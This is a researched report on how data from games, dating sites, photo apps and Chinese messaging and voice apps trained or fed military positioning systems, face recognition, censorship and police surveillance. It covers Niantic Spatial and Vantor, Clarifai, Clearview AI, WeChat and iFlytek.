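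The researchers offered MicKey (2024) as a proof of concept. It takes two photographs of the same scene and estimates, in metres, where one camera stood relative to the other, even when the cameras faced each other. The network predicts the distance and direction of recognisable points in each photograph, and the software then lines up the two sets of points. Because MicKey was trained on many places, it can work somewhere new with one reference photograph and no prepared map. Niantic trained it on a tiny fraction of its scans and released that fraction to academic researchers. ACE-G (2025), from researchers at the company's successor, applies training on many places to the one-network-per-place approach. It splits each network into a large part that all places share, trained on tens of thousands of scenes, and a small code specific to each place.

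This ability to generalise matters more to an army than the stored landmarks do. Players filmed fountains and murals in peaceful towns, but few filmed the bridges, tree lines and factory yards where soldiers need to know their position. Some countries have hardly any scans, including China, where regulators declined to license games of this kind in 2017. War also changes the scenery, so a map of a street can go out of date in a day. A model that has learned how buildings and streets look from different angles could work from a few pictures a drone took that morning.

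Brian McClendon, Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer and one of the creators of Google Earth, calls the player data "very high-quality ground training data for other lower-quality datasets" in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that’s now training robots* (Gioino, 2026). He says the company trains its models on a few places that it has in great detail, then applies them to the rougher data that exists for everywhere else. He was describing the company's general approach, in an article mainly about delivery robots. But if the approach works as he says, a scan of a statue in Utrecht could help locate a vehicle in a town where nobody ever played the game.

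It is uncertain how far what models learn from players' scans carries over to military settings. Niantic Spatial's *Building a Shared Coordinate System for GPS-Denied Operations Across Air and Ground* (2026) lists dense tree cover, unmapped interiors, deserts and open sea as difficult, and much military activity happens in such places. Models trained on public images can also do some of the same work, so it is unclear how much the players' videos added. The technique has still advanced quickly. In December 2026 the company released Vega, a foundation model that can map hundreds of square metres in a few seconds and match a photograph taken at night, or years later, against a single map (*Introducing Vega*). The company describes the training material only as "real-world data" and offers the model for positioning where GPS does not work.

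### Thirty billion images, not scans

*Trouw*'s figure of nearly 30 billion scans, which NL Times and DroneXL repeat, is almost certainly a count of images. Gioino reports 30 billion images and "hundreds of millions" of scans, and Brachmann and Prisacariu say each scan contains hundreds of images. At 100 to 300 images per scan, 30 billion images would come from 100 to 300 million scans. Three hundred images per scan matches the original instructions, since a ten-second video at 30 frames a second has 300 frames.

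The rate of collection also suggests that Niantic had not gathered 30 billion scans. It was receiving about a million scans a week in late 2024. At that pace, it would have collected around 260 million in the five years from mid-2020 to mid-2025, and 30 billion would have taken more than 570 years.

The corrected number is still large, with an average of 10 to 30 scans for each of the 10 million locations, taken at different hours and in different seasons. The scans may not all come from Pokémon Go, although press accounts tend to assume they do. Brachmann and Prisacariu also mention scans from Niantic's other games and from Scaniverse, its scanning app.

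### Military buyers and the sale to Scopely

Two days after Niantic announced the Large Geospatial Model, McClendon, then its senior vice-president of engineering, spoke at an event held by the investigative group Bellingcat. 404 Media's *Pokémon Go Data ‘Adding Amplitude to War Is Obviously an Issue’* recounts his exchange there with Nick Waters, a Bellingcat analyst and former British Army officer. Waters said such models would be "unbelievably useful" to the military and asked whether armed forces might buy them. McClendon replied that he "could definitely see" it, but that it would be an issue if the use were specific to the military and "adding amplitude to war".

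This answer to an audience question shows that a senior executive thought military sales were plausible about a year before the company announced one, while players were still sending in a million scans a week. It doesn't show that Niantic had a defence product in mind. The company's 2024 account of the model had named AR glasses, robotics, logistics and urban planning among its uses, but not defence.

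DroneXL traces a military connection back to Keyhole, a mapping firm that Niantic's founder, John Hanke, had run. In 2003 Keyhole took money from In-Q-Tel, a venture fund financed by the CIA, which stated that year that Keyhole's services supported US troops in Iraq. Google bought Keyhole in 2004, and Hanke went on to lead the team behind Google Earth and Google Maps. Given this history, Niantic's management probably knew the military value of maps, but it is poor evidence that they designed the scanning for a military customer. The AR features that Niantic described in 2020 do need such scans.

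In 2025 Scopely, a games company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, bought Niantic's games, including Pokémon Go, for $3.5 billion. The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* dates the purchase to March, and DroneXL reports that the deal closed in late May. The mapping business kept the scans and became a separate company, Niantic Spatial, led by Hanke.

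The sale ended the supply of new scans. Niantic Spatial told the games site Kotaku that planning for the move to Scopely included stopping AR scanning in the game and ending the sharing of the game's data with Niantic Spatial (Shepard, 2026, *Pokémon Go Data Wasn’t Shared With Drone Company, Niantic Spatial Says*).

The two statements cover only the present flow of data and do not mention who has the archive of old scans. Shepard writes that Niantic Spatial owns all of the old scans, and *Trouw* reported the same. This is very likely right in substance, since the company told Gioino in March 2026 that its system compares a robot's images with public datasets and "proprietary datasets we've collected". But "owns" is imprecise, because according to *Trouw* players granted Niantic a licence. Niantic Spatial probably has a copy of the videos with broad rights to use them and pass them on.

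### The partnership with Vantor

Vantor, known until October 2025 as Maxar Intelligence, sells satellite imagery and mapping software. It is a prime contractor to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US armed forces and intelligence services. Vantor (2025) announced in December that it and Niantic Spatial would combine their positioning systems so that a drone and a person on the ground could share coordinates without GPS.

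Niantic Spatial's system locates soldiers, vehicles and robots on the ground by comparing a camera's view with the company's own model. Vantor's Raptor software compares a drone's view with 3-D terrain that Vantor built from more than two decades of satellite images. A drone in flight would therefore rely on Vantor's terrain, and any contribution from Pokémon Go scans would come mainly through the ground system, so the popular claim that the scans steer military drones is partly wrong. Because the two systems share a set of coordinates, better positioning for a soldier who reports a location could still make the drone overhead more useful.

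Niantic Spatial is explicit about the military purpose. Its March 2026 account of the partnership includes "a soldier-borne device" among the equipment that would share coordinates, and one of its panellists mentions handheld devices running ATAK, a map application common in the US armed forces. The company's sales page *Spatial solutions for mission-critical operations* advertises the Large Geospatial Model for autonomous systems and teams of people and machines.

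The combination also addresses a weakness in ground positioning. With millions of places to search, a visual system usually needs a rough location before it can choose which map to compare. Niantic Spatial acknowledges that this first estimate has normally come from GPS, which can be jammed. A terrain model of the whole globe offers another way to get the rough location, which the ground system can then refine.

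NextGen Defense reports that Raptor alone locates aircraft to within 7 metres. Niantic Spatial claims that the integrated system cut error by up to 70% in early testing, to roughly 1.5 metres in many scenarios. The 70% and 1.5-metre figures are consistent if the comparison is with ordinary GPS at an error of five metres. The result is therefore for favourable conditions, and the company gives no location, equipment or number of trials.

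It is also unclear whether the companies carried out the tests they had promised. According to the December release, field testing of the integrated system was planned for early 2026. The March account mentions only "early testing", which could mean outdoor trials or running the software on recorded video. In June both companies told Taylor that the partnership was still in its early stages. Some testing of the joint software is therefore documented, but no field trial or use by an armed force is.

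A US Army contract with Vantor, worth up to $217 million, has added to the confusion. Taylor ends his article with it and describes it as being for training software. According to a February 2026 release from Vantor (2026), the contract funds One World Terrain, a programme that supplies realistic 3-D landscapes for simulators and mission rehearsal, and the $217 million maximum covers one year plus four optional years. Vantor has worked on the programme since 2019, long before it had any agreement with Niantic Spatial, and builds the landscapes from satellite and drone data. The Decoder found no public evidence that Pokémon Go scans would be part of the contract. The contract and the Niantic Spatial partnership do use the same Vantor terrain product, which may be why reports mention them together.

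### What the companies admit and deny

*Trouw* linked Pokémon Go players to Niantic Spatial's defence partnership with Vantor in early June 2026, and the companies' replies were published over the following week. Vantor told the newspaper that it would not use the game's data, but declined to say whether the model it planned to deploy had been trained on the scans. Niantic Spatial had already told *Trouw*, when asked about the delivery company Coco Robotics, that the scans trained an "early version" of its model. It said it had nothing new to share about the defence partnership. It later told Shepard that sharing the scans was not part of the Vantor agreement. Both companies told Taylor that no ground scans from the game had gone to Vantor and that the scans had trained Niantic's foundation models.

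Shepard's article goes a little further than these replies, reporting that Vantor denied that Pokémon Go data was used to create the model. *Trouw* asked about this directly and got no answer, so its account is safer to rely on.

| Link in the data pipeline | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Players' scans trained Niantic's positioning networks and later foundation models | Documented | Brachmann and Prisacariu; both companies' statements to Taylor |
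| Niantic Spatial supplies the ground half of the joint system | Documented | Vantor's December 2025 release |
| Niantic Spatial still has the old scans | Reported, and very likely | *Trouw*, Shepard |
| The model in the joint system learned from the scans | Inferred | See below |
| Vantor received the scans | Denied by both companies | Statements to Taylor |
| The scans help Vantor's software to position drones in the air | No evidence | Vantor describes its own terrain data |

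The dispute depends entirely on the inference in the fourth row, which is a strong one. In the December release, McClendon credits "our Large Geospatial Model" with letting the joint system work in a shared frame of reference. Niantic Spatial accepts that the scans helped train its foundation models, and the Large Geospatial Model is the one it was offering. The inference would be wrong only if the company had trained a separate version for Vantor without the scans, which neither company has claimed. Even a later version might still reflect the scans if its training started from the earlier model's weights.

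"Early version" also seems to understate the scans' role. In March 2026 McClendon described the player data, in the present tense, as the high-quality material from which models learn to handle poorer data. The company told Gioino that no single source defines its model and that it increasingly learns from data that business customers generate. Both accounts can be true if the scans are a shrinking share of the data but still the most precise part of it. Neither account includes a figure for the scans' contribution.

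Niantic Spatial's main defence is that its models are the product of training and are "not a copy of or a means of accessing the underlying scans". Even if that is right, it does not address De Hingh's objection to what his footage might help to build.

In *Trouw*, Jeroen van den Hoven, an ethicist at Delft University of Technology, attributed the system's rapid development to the scans. He said players had contributed to military applications indirectly, "perhaps minimally but still effectively". His claim about speed is plausible, since few organisations could film 10 million places on foot, but he offered no comparison with a model built without the scans. He did not object to the technology itself, and said it would be a good development if it helped Ukraine win a just war. He was more worried that it might fall into the wrong hands and that companies mislead players about where their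 data goes.

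## Photo apps, dating sites and face recognition

Niantic's players filmed places, while users of photo apps, dating sites and social networks have supplied pictures of faces, which developers have used to build tools for identifying people. Buyers of these tools include police forces, immigration officers, airports and armed forces.

### How a network learns to recognise a face

A face-recognition network turns a photograph of a face into a short list of numbers, known as an embedding or faceprint. The iPhone's Photos app uses 128 numbers, according to *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026). No single number represents a simple feature such as the width of a nose. The system compares faces by the distance between their lists. Developers train the network to produce lists that are close together for photographs of the same person and far apart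 for photographs of different people.

This training needs several photographs of each person filed under one name. In a common method, the developer feeds in three at a time: a photograph a, another photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else. If f(x) is the list of numbers for photograph x, the error is

max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + m)

where m is a safety margin, often 0.2. Suppose the squared distance from a to p is 0.9 and from a to n is 1.0. The right pair is already closer, but only by 0.1, so the error is 0.1 and the algorithm shifts the weights to pull p in and push n away. Once the gap reaches 0.2 the error is zero and these three pictures have nothing more to teach. The useful examples are therefore hard ones, such as a man at 20 and at 40 next to a picture of his brother.

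The trained network can compare people who were not in its training data. It computes the list of numbers for a new photograph and reports a match when the distance to a stored list falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold finds more true matches but also produces more false ones. The number of false matches also grows with the number of faces searched. At one false match per million comparisons, checking a visitor against 1,000 employees would produce a false match about once in a thousand searches, while a single search of 60 billion photographs would produce about 60,000.

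A face recognition system can use photographs as training data or as part of its gallery, the stored collection it searches. It can find someone in the gallery even if the network never trained on their face. A picture used only for training may make the system better at finding other people, but the system cannot find the person pictured.

Tagged social media photos are very well suited to training face recognition, because the tag supplies the name and people post themselves at different ages, in bad light and from odd angles. Facebook demonstrated this in 2014 with DeepFace, a network it trained on 4.4 million of its users' photographs of 4,030 people, about 1,100 each. The network first learned to identify which of the 4,030 people a photograph showed. Facebook then used the numbers from the layer just before the output as an embedding for anyone's face. On a standard test of whether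 two photographs show the same person, DeepFace was right 97.35% of the time, against about 97.5% for humans.

Facebook and Google most likely hold the largest collections of face images but do not distribute them, according to The New York Times' *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face* (2019). Developers without a social network had to get images elsewhere.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

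Matt Zeiler founded Clarifai, an image-recognition company in New York, in 2013. The next year he wrote to Maxwell Krohn, a co-founder of the dating site OkCupid, that "OKCupid must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) quotes the email from court documents. All of OkCupid's founders had already invested in Clarifai.

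According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million users' photographs in September 2014, along with demographic and location information about each user. The site's president and chief technology officer were directly involved. The two companies signed no formal agreement, and OkCupid set no restrictions on use. Clarifai paid nothing and did no work for OkCupid in return, so the headline of Privacy Guides' *OkCupid Settles After Selling 3 Million Photos to a Facial Recognition Company* (2026) is wrong to call this a sale. OkCupid's privacy policy allowed it to share personal information with service providers, business partners and sister companies, or with others if it first told users and let them opt out. Clarifai fitted none of these categories, and OkCupid did not tell its users.

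OkCupid neither admitted nor denied these FTC allegations, but Clarifai had confirmed the central one years earlier. Zeiler told the *Times* in 2019 that his company had built a face database from OkCupid images and used it for a service that identified the age, sex and race of faces. The photographs were better suited to that purpose than to identifying individuals. The FTC refers to the data of "millions" of users and to nearly three million photographs, an average of at most one and a half per user. That is few for teaching a network that two pictures show the same person, though a single picture can still serve as the non-matching face when a network is trained on sets of three. The photographs came with users' demographic details, which could serve as labels for training a network to estimate age and sex, but it is an inference that Clarifai used them that way.

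In 2017 the Pentagon hired Clarifai for Project Maven, a programme to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Bloomberg's *How One AI Startup Decided to Embrace Military Work, Despite Controversy* reports that the company had earlier discussed military contracts with its staff and decided to avoid them, according to three people who knew of the conversation. Zeiler said he had never ruled them out. Amy Liu, an employee, said the Maven contract was worth $7 million for six months, which Clarifai would not confirm. People familiar with the project said it was much larger than any of the company's commercial deals. In 2018 Clarifai set up a subsidiary, Neural Net One, solely for government customers.

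There is no public evidence that the OkCupid photographs were used in the Maven work, and the FTC's complaint does not mention Maven. Liz O'Sullivan, who oversaw one of Clarifai's face databases, left the company in protest in early 2019. In an interview with the University of North Carolina's alumni association, she criticises Maven because its object detection could end up in autonomous weapons, and face recognition because it allows tracking at a distance, but she does not connect the two.

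The technical case for a link is also weak. From 1,500 metres up, each pixel covers ten centimetres of ground even with a lens that has ten times the focal length of a phone's, so a face would be about two pixels wide. Much of a head viewed from above is hair. Portraits from a dating site would do little to help identify people in such images.

Zeiler wrote in Clarifai's *Why We're Part of Project Maven* (2018) that the project used the same technology any business could buy. If that included the service for guessing age, sex and race, the Pentagon could have used it like any other customer, but nobody has shown that it did. Zeiler also told the *Times* that he would sell face recognition to foreign governments, military operations and police departments in the right circumstances, but his statement does not document a sale.

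OkCupid denied the transfer for years. According to the FTC, while the *Times* was preparing its 2019 article, executives drafted a statement that obscured what had happened, and the company told users who asked that it had not released their information to Clarifai. The FTC opened an investigation after the article appeared and had to go to court to get OkCupid's documents. It announced a settlement on 30 March 2026. Under the terms listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Trade Commission reached settlement with OkCupid* (2026), OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas may not misrepresent how they handle personal information and must file annual compliance reports. The order would last 20 years once a federal court in Texas approves it. The FTC did not fine OkCupid because it cannot do so for a first violation of this kind.

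Clarifai was not a defendant, and the listed terms do not require it to delete anything. On 7 April it nevertheless certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photographs, which it had received more than eleven years earlier. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The deletion of the models matters more, but the published evidence for it is Clarifai's statement to Trahan's office. Clarifai also told the office that it had not shared the data with third parties, which does not rule out that it licensed the models. It did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models there had been or how long they were in use.

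The FTC had a case against OkCupid only because the transfer broke the promises in the company's privacy policy. Zeiler told the *Times* in 2019 that he had a deal with a large social media company, which he declined to name, to train face recognition on its users' images, and that the company's terms of service permitted it. That deal has attracted far less attention than the OkCupid photographs.

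### Ever and Paravision

Ever was a free photo storage app with the slogan "Make memories". In May 2019, Solon and Farivar revealed in *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business* (2019) that the app's owner, Everalbum, was also selling face recognition to businesses. The chief executive, Doug Aley, explained that a free photo app with some paid features "wasn't going to be a venture-scale business" (repeated in Security Today's *Photo Storage App Reportedly Used Customers*, 2019). He saw the app's more than 13 billion images as valuable for developing an algorithm.

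The same firm ran the app and trained the model, so no data passed between companies, and the firm said it did not share users' photographs with its face-recognition customers. Users supplied the labels when they tagged friends in their albums. The app's face recognition was on by default and could not be turned off, except for users in Illinois, Texas, Washington state and the European Union, which had stricter laws on biometric data. The firm was evidently able to ask for consent where the law required it.

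The FTC alleged that Everalbum used faces from users' photographs on four occasions to develop face recognition, and that it put one of the resulting systems into both its app and its commercial service. According to the National Law Review, the company also combined users' faces with public datasets between September 2017 and August 2019. A full account of the finished model would therefore have to separate what the app's photographs contributed from what the public images contributed.

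Everalbum's business arm, then called Ever AI, promised potential military customers that it could "enhance surveillance capabilities" and "identify and act on threats", according to the 2019 investigation quoted on Kalbag's blog. It also offered police forces face recognition for body-camera recordings and live video. As of May 2019, however, it had signed contracts only with private firms, not with law enforcement, military or national security agencies. In early 2021 FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra (2021) described its clients as including security and air travel firms. By then the business had become Paravision, and its *Why we are closing the Ever photo storage service* had listed government services among its fields without naming an agency. Military use of the Ever-trained model is therefore documented only as a sales pitch.

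The FTC announced its case in January 2021 and later made the settlement final. Everalbum had to delete the photographs of users who had closed their accounts, which it had kept despite promising to delete them. It also had to delete the embeddings of users who had not expressly agreed to face recognition, and any models it had developed with users' photographs. This was an early order to delete trained models as well as data. Paravision told Biometric Update (*FTC declares facial recognition surveillance tech dangerous*) that it had already closed Ever in August 2020 and released a new model in September that used no Ever users' data.

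That switch comes close to a natural experiment on how much the users' photographs mattered. Ever had placed first among US entrants in November 2018 in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to Engadget's *Ever quietly trained facial recognition AI using its photo storage app* (2019). Aley said that a system fed "many millions of faces" would be more accurate. Paravision's new model was ready within weeks of the app's closure, so the company must have lined up other training data before then. It kept its business, which suggests that customers found the replacement good enough.

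NIST publishes results for each model that a company submits, so comparing Paravision's models from before and after September 2020 could test Aley's view more strictly. A lower error rate in the later model would prove little by itself, because error rates were falling across the industry. Paravision's ranking against rivals that had kept their data would be more informative. Even then, the Ever photographs might have helped the later model indirectly, because engineers who have built one good model know which network designs work and can use the old model to sort and label the new data.

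### Photographs that anyone could download

Some developers used photographs that were already public, so they did not need a company's permission. Researchers at the University of Washington built the MegaFace dataset from pictures that users of the photo-sharing site Flickr had posted under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. Its training set held 4.7 million photographs of about 672,000 people. The university also ran a contest in which algorithms had to find a person among up to a million strangers.

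The licences came from photographers, who could permit copying of a picture but could hardly consent for the people in it. Harvey's *Creative Commons Biometrics* mentions a *New York Times* investigation that found family and wedding photographs in MegaFace. Harvey runs a project that traces who uses such datasets. For a 2019 report by the *Munich Security Conference*, the project counted 24 million photographs that face-recognition researchers had used without the subjects' cooperation, mostly from Flickr and US search engines. The users included Google, Microsoft, the Chinese companies SenseTime and Tencent, and China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution.

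The count covers several datasets, so it does not prove that the Chinese military university used MegaFace in particular. The *Times* reported that academics associated with the university used another dataset, Brainwash, which Stanford researchers had made from camera footage of a San Francisco café. Megvii, a company that has supplied technology for monitoring the Uighur minority, also used Brainwash.

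The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace in June 2020, saying that the contest was over and the upkeep too burdensome. By then other researchers had copies, and datasets derived from it stayed in circulation. The university could control access to this collection of public images only while its server was the main source.

NTechLab, a small Russian company, won the MegaFace contest in 2015 ahead of an entry from Google. A few months later it launched FindFace, a consumer app. A user took a picture of a stranger, and the app searched profile photographs on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, for the most similar faces. The photographer Egor Tsvetkov used it to find the profiles of people he had photographed on the metro. Others used it to expose women who had appeared in pornography.

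The app brought NTechLab publicity, and the company turned to government customers. Moscow began using its software on the city's camera network in 2017 and moved to large-scale live recognition in 2020. FindFace closed to the public in 2018. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated Nikolay Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Moscow police had used face recognition to trace him after he carried a cardboard figure of a jailed protester on the metro.

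FindFace searched VKontakte photographs, and its maker, NTechLab, supplied Moscow. Both facts are well established, but they do not show that VKontakte photographs trained the city's system. The photographs were the app's gallery, the set of images it searched for a match, and the city needs a different gallery, chiefly police lists of wanted people. The app certainly gave NTechLab a large trial on real faces, and the company might also have used profile pictures for training, but that use is inferred.

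### Clearview AI's collection

Clearview AI gathers photographs without a consumer product of its own. It copies them from public websites, including the social media accounts of other companies' users, and does not need those companies to agree. It then computes what a US appeals court called "facial vectors" for the faces in them. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. The judgment, *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), notes that these pages can reveal a person's identity, relationships, and political and religious affiliations.

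The latest figure for the collection is 60 billion faces, from the headline of Vlačihová's article *60 miliard tváří* on the Czech site Lupa.cz. This must be a count of images, since it is more than seven times the world's population. If each face were stored as 128 four-byte numbers, like Apple's faceprints, the collection would take up about 31 terabytes, which fits on a few large disks. False matches are a serious problem in a gallery of that size. Even at one error per billion comparisons, a search would return about 60 strangers, so an investigator has to treat the results as leads.

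Clearview's customers once included private companies, such as the department store Macy's. It has served only government agencies and their contractors since at least 2022, when it reached a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union. Cushing and Masnick, of the technology site Techdirt, list US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) among the agencies that have spent heavily on it. Pipitone, in *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020*, reports that officers at Nashville's airport have used it since May 2020. The Bureau of Indian Affairs uses it in missing-person cases. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found in the bureau's records that Clearview was operating there months before the bureau published a notice seeking six accounts. Ukraine's defence ministry began using Clearview in March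 2022, for purposes including identifying dead soldiers.

Lacsina reports in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that in September 2026 the company was testing a tool that matches a face and then searches for the person's possible addresses, employers, aliases, associates and social media accounts. A photo posted for friends could become the starting point for an automated background report.

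Courts have restricted Clearview but have not stopped it. The 2022 settlement bars it from giving private parties access except in compliance with Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, and requires it to let Illinois residents opt out. Separate lawsuits on behalf of people across the United States led to a deal that put no new limits on its business. Because Clearview could not afford a large payment, class members would have shared the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. On 13 July 2026 the appeals court set the deal aside because no one from the one-share group had represented it in the negotiations.

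The judges did not object to leaving Clearview's business intact. They thought the company unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement, and called the nationwide claim speculative because the plaintiffs alleged only that Clearview had copied pictures that were already public. This is a harder case for the law than OkCupid's, because OkCupid broke promises to its users while Clearview had made none to these people. The strongest US claims against Clearview come from a state law that protects biometric data directly, and most Americans live in states without a similar law. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that the attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia opposed the settlement.

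European law is stricter on paper. Vlačihová calls Clearview a test of whether Europeans can enforce their data-protection rights, and thinks the test is going badly. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office fined the company in 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. Clearview was still fighting both in October 2026. It argues that its technology does not monitor people's behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The second claim is plausible because Clearview's customers pay to search the photographs themselves, whereas Paravision could replace its training data and keep selling a model.

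## Messaging and voice apps in China

Chinese internet companies have less choice about serving the state than Clarifai, Everalbum and Clearview, which sought government customers. Regulators can fine Chinese companies or revoke their licences if they fail to block prohibited content, and China's Cybersecurity Law requires them to give security agencies "technical support". What people send through an app can therefore be used for state control even if no one sells it.

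### WeChat's list of fingerprints

The best evidence concerns WeChat, a messaging app that had 1.15 billion monthly users in late 2019. Its owner, Tencent, runs it under two sets of rules. An account first registered to a mainland Chinese phone number stays under Chinese terms of service even if its owner later switches to a foreign number. Tencent censors what these accounts send and receive without telling the sender or the recipient. All other accounts fall under terms issued in Singapore, and researchers found no censorship of messages between them.

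Someone asked Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital surveillance, whether these foreign accounts were also free from monitoring. The group thought they were, then designed experiments to check. *We Chat, They Watch* (2020) describes them.

Monitoring is hard to detect because it changes nothing that users can see, but the way WeChat blocks files offered an indirect test. Deciding whether a picture is politically sensitive takes time, since the software has to compare it with banned images and read any text in it. Tencent's server therefore first checks the file's hash, a 16-byte fingerprint computed from its contents. If the hash is on a blacklist, the server blocks the file at once. If not, the server usually lets the file through, analyses it afterwards and blacklists the hash if it finds the file sensitive. A new sensitive file thus tends to get through once before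 the server starts blocking copies.

Citizen Lab set up two group chats, one with three accounts registered to Canadian numbers and the other with two Canadian accounts and one registered in mainland China. The researchers sent a sensitive file in the all-Canadian chat, then in the mixed chat. A file the server had not yet analysed would normally reach the Chinese account, so an immediate block would mean the server had already analysed the file when it was sent in the all-Canadian chat.

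Each trial needed a file that nobody had sent on WeChat before. The researchers started with a Word document naming Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, and a cartoon mourning the dissident and Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo. They gave each copy a new hash by adding random characters to the document or random bytes after the end of the image. As a control, they sent similar new files directly to the Chinese account.

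| Files sent to the China-registered account | Blocked at once, after a first sending among Canadian accounts | Blocked at once, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents | 3 of 3 | 0 of more than 100 |
| Sensitive images | 60 of 60 | 49 of 60 |
| Harmless images sharing a hash with a sensitive one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The result for sensitive images is less clear because WeChat could by then recognise some of them immediately. Even so, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

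A test with harmless images showed that WeChat used images sent in the all-Canadian chat to censor the mixed chat. WeChat's hash function, MD5, has a known weakness that lets someone make two different files with the same hash. The researchers made 20 such pairs, each with one sensitive and one harmless image. They sent the sensitive images in the all-Canadian chat and the harmless ones in the mixed chat a minute later, and WeChat blocked all 20 harmless images. When they didn't send the sensitive images first, all 20 harmless images arrived.

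Recalling a document did not stop WeChat from censoring it. WeChat lets users recall a message within two minutes, and its support pages advised users in the European Union to do this to remove personal information. In ten trials, the researchers sent a document among foreign accounts and recalled it immediately. An hour later, WeChat still blocked the document for the Chinese account in every trial, including the five that used an account registered in Belgium.

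### What "train" means in the WeChat study

WeChat keeps the hash of a flagged file so that it can block copies faster, according to Citizen Lab's companion Q&A, *WeChat Surveillance Explained*. Citizen Lab wrote that WeChat uses foreign users' files to "train and build up" its censorship system, but the only step it documented is this storage of hashes.

That is not training in the machine-learning sense. A model trained on pictures of Liu Xiaobo gets better at recognizing other pictures of him, whereas a hash matches only exact copies of a file. This is why the researchers could make as many new files as they wanted by adding a few random bytes. Their test with harmless images supports this, because software that judged the images by appearance would have had no reason to block them. The software that decided which files were sensitive existed before anyone sent them.

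Tencent may also use the files to improve that software, but the experiments could not detect this. In the control tests, WeChat caught 17, 14 and 18 of 20 new copies of the cartoon on three successive test days. Detection did not clearly improve, although WeChat's server had received dozens of copies by the last day. This is weak evidence that Tencent does not use the files this way, since WeChat was already censoring the cartoon before the study and may have had little room to improve. A better test would send many pictures of a new subject between foreign accounts, then check whether WeChat blocks different pictures of that subject for a Chinese account.

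Tencent may want foreign users' files as examples of banned content, because people in China who cannot discuss a banned topic will supply few. Citizen Lab raised this possibility along with two more innocent ones. Scanning all accounts may be easier to engineer than scanning only some, or Tencent may scan foreign accounts for other material, such as terrorist content. The group found no evidence that the Chinese government had directed the scanning, and it could not test with its method whether WeChat also monitors the text of chats.

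Tencent did not answer the researchers' letter of January 2020 or their reminder in February. When one researcher requested their own data under Canadian privacy law, the company supplied account details, contacts and login devices but nothing about hashes. After publication, Tencent said that everything international users share among themselves "is private", according to Inquirer's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship*. This does not contradict the finding, since a server can scan a file automatically without showing it to anyone. Tencent had earlier denied that WeChat stores or analyses chats at all, a claim that Quartz's *Tencent’s WeChat denies storing chat history* disputes. The experiments show that the denial was false for documents and images at the time of the tests.

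In a newer case, messages may have been used directly as intelligence. *Chinese police contact with members of an overseas WeChat group* (2026) recounts that Chinese police contacted members of a group that had been discussing a vigil. A Citizen Lab researcher suggested to the *Guardian* that a single member with a mainland number could expose everyone in such a group. WeChat's privacy policy allows some processing in mainland China when a foreign account chats with a Chinese one. The researcher thought WeChat might have reported the group to a government body, which then identified the members, but this is a hypothesis, and a member could also have informed the police. The 2020 experiments did not show any data reaching the police.

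### iFlytek's voice apps and police systems

iFlytek, a speech-technology company based in Anhui province, sells to consumers and to the police. According to Human Rights Watch's *China Voice Biometric Collection Threatens Privacy* (2017), it produced 80% of China's speech-recognition technology and counted 890 million users for its consumer products, which included a voice assistant for Android phones.

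iFlytek's police work is well documented, largely on its own website and in official tenders. The company helped the Ministry of Public Security build a national database of voice patterns, supplied collection equipment to police in Anhui and Xinjiang, and ran a laboratory jointly with the ministry's forensics centre. Police in Anhui tested a system, from iFlytek and a telephone company, that listened to calls for the voices of wanted people. In 2017, a speech-recognition expert told Human Rights Watch that such a system could follow at most 50 lines at once to find one voice.

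Police built their voice database by recording suspects, migrant workers and, in Xinjiang, passport applicants, and they linked each recording to an identity number. By 2015 they had collected 70,000 voice patterns in Anhui. These recordings serve as a gallery, a set of known voices to compare with an unknown one. As with faces, training a recognition model works best with several samples from each of many people. An app that people use every day under their own accounts could supply far more of these than a police station.

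That iFlytek used its app recordings this way is an inference. Human Rights Watch wrote only that the consumer data could help improve software for purposes "potentially including surveillance", and that it was unclear how much personal information the company shared with the ministry. iFlytek's privacy statement allowed disclosure at the request of government departments, but this does not show that any took place. Like Everalbum, iFlytek could also train a model on its own users' data and sell the model without handing over any recordings.

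iFlytek did not answer Human Rights Watch's letter of August 2017, which asked about its business with the ministry. Mozur and Bradsher (2017), in *China’s A.I. Advances Help Its Tech Industry, and State Security*, an article for *The New York Times*, got no comment on the Human Rights Watch findings either, but reported the company's position that it would not stop gathering data. That remark mostly concerned self-driving cars and is not an admission about voice apps. On the police database, the company's leadership was openly supportive. In 2014 its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, who was also a delegate to the national legislature, urged the authorities to build it faster.

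In October 2019 the United States put iFlytek on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named, over alleged abuses of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Biometric Update counted 28 additions, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the face-recognition company Megvii. The measure limits iFlytek's access to American components and software but does not restrict the recordings it collects in China.

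### Police data in commercial products

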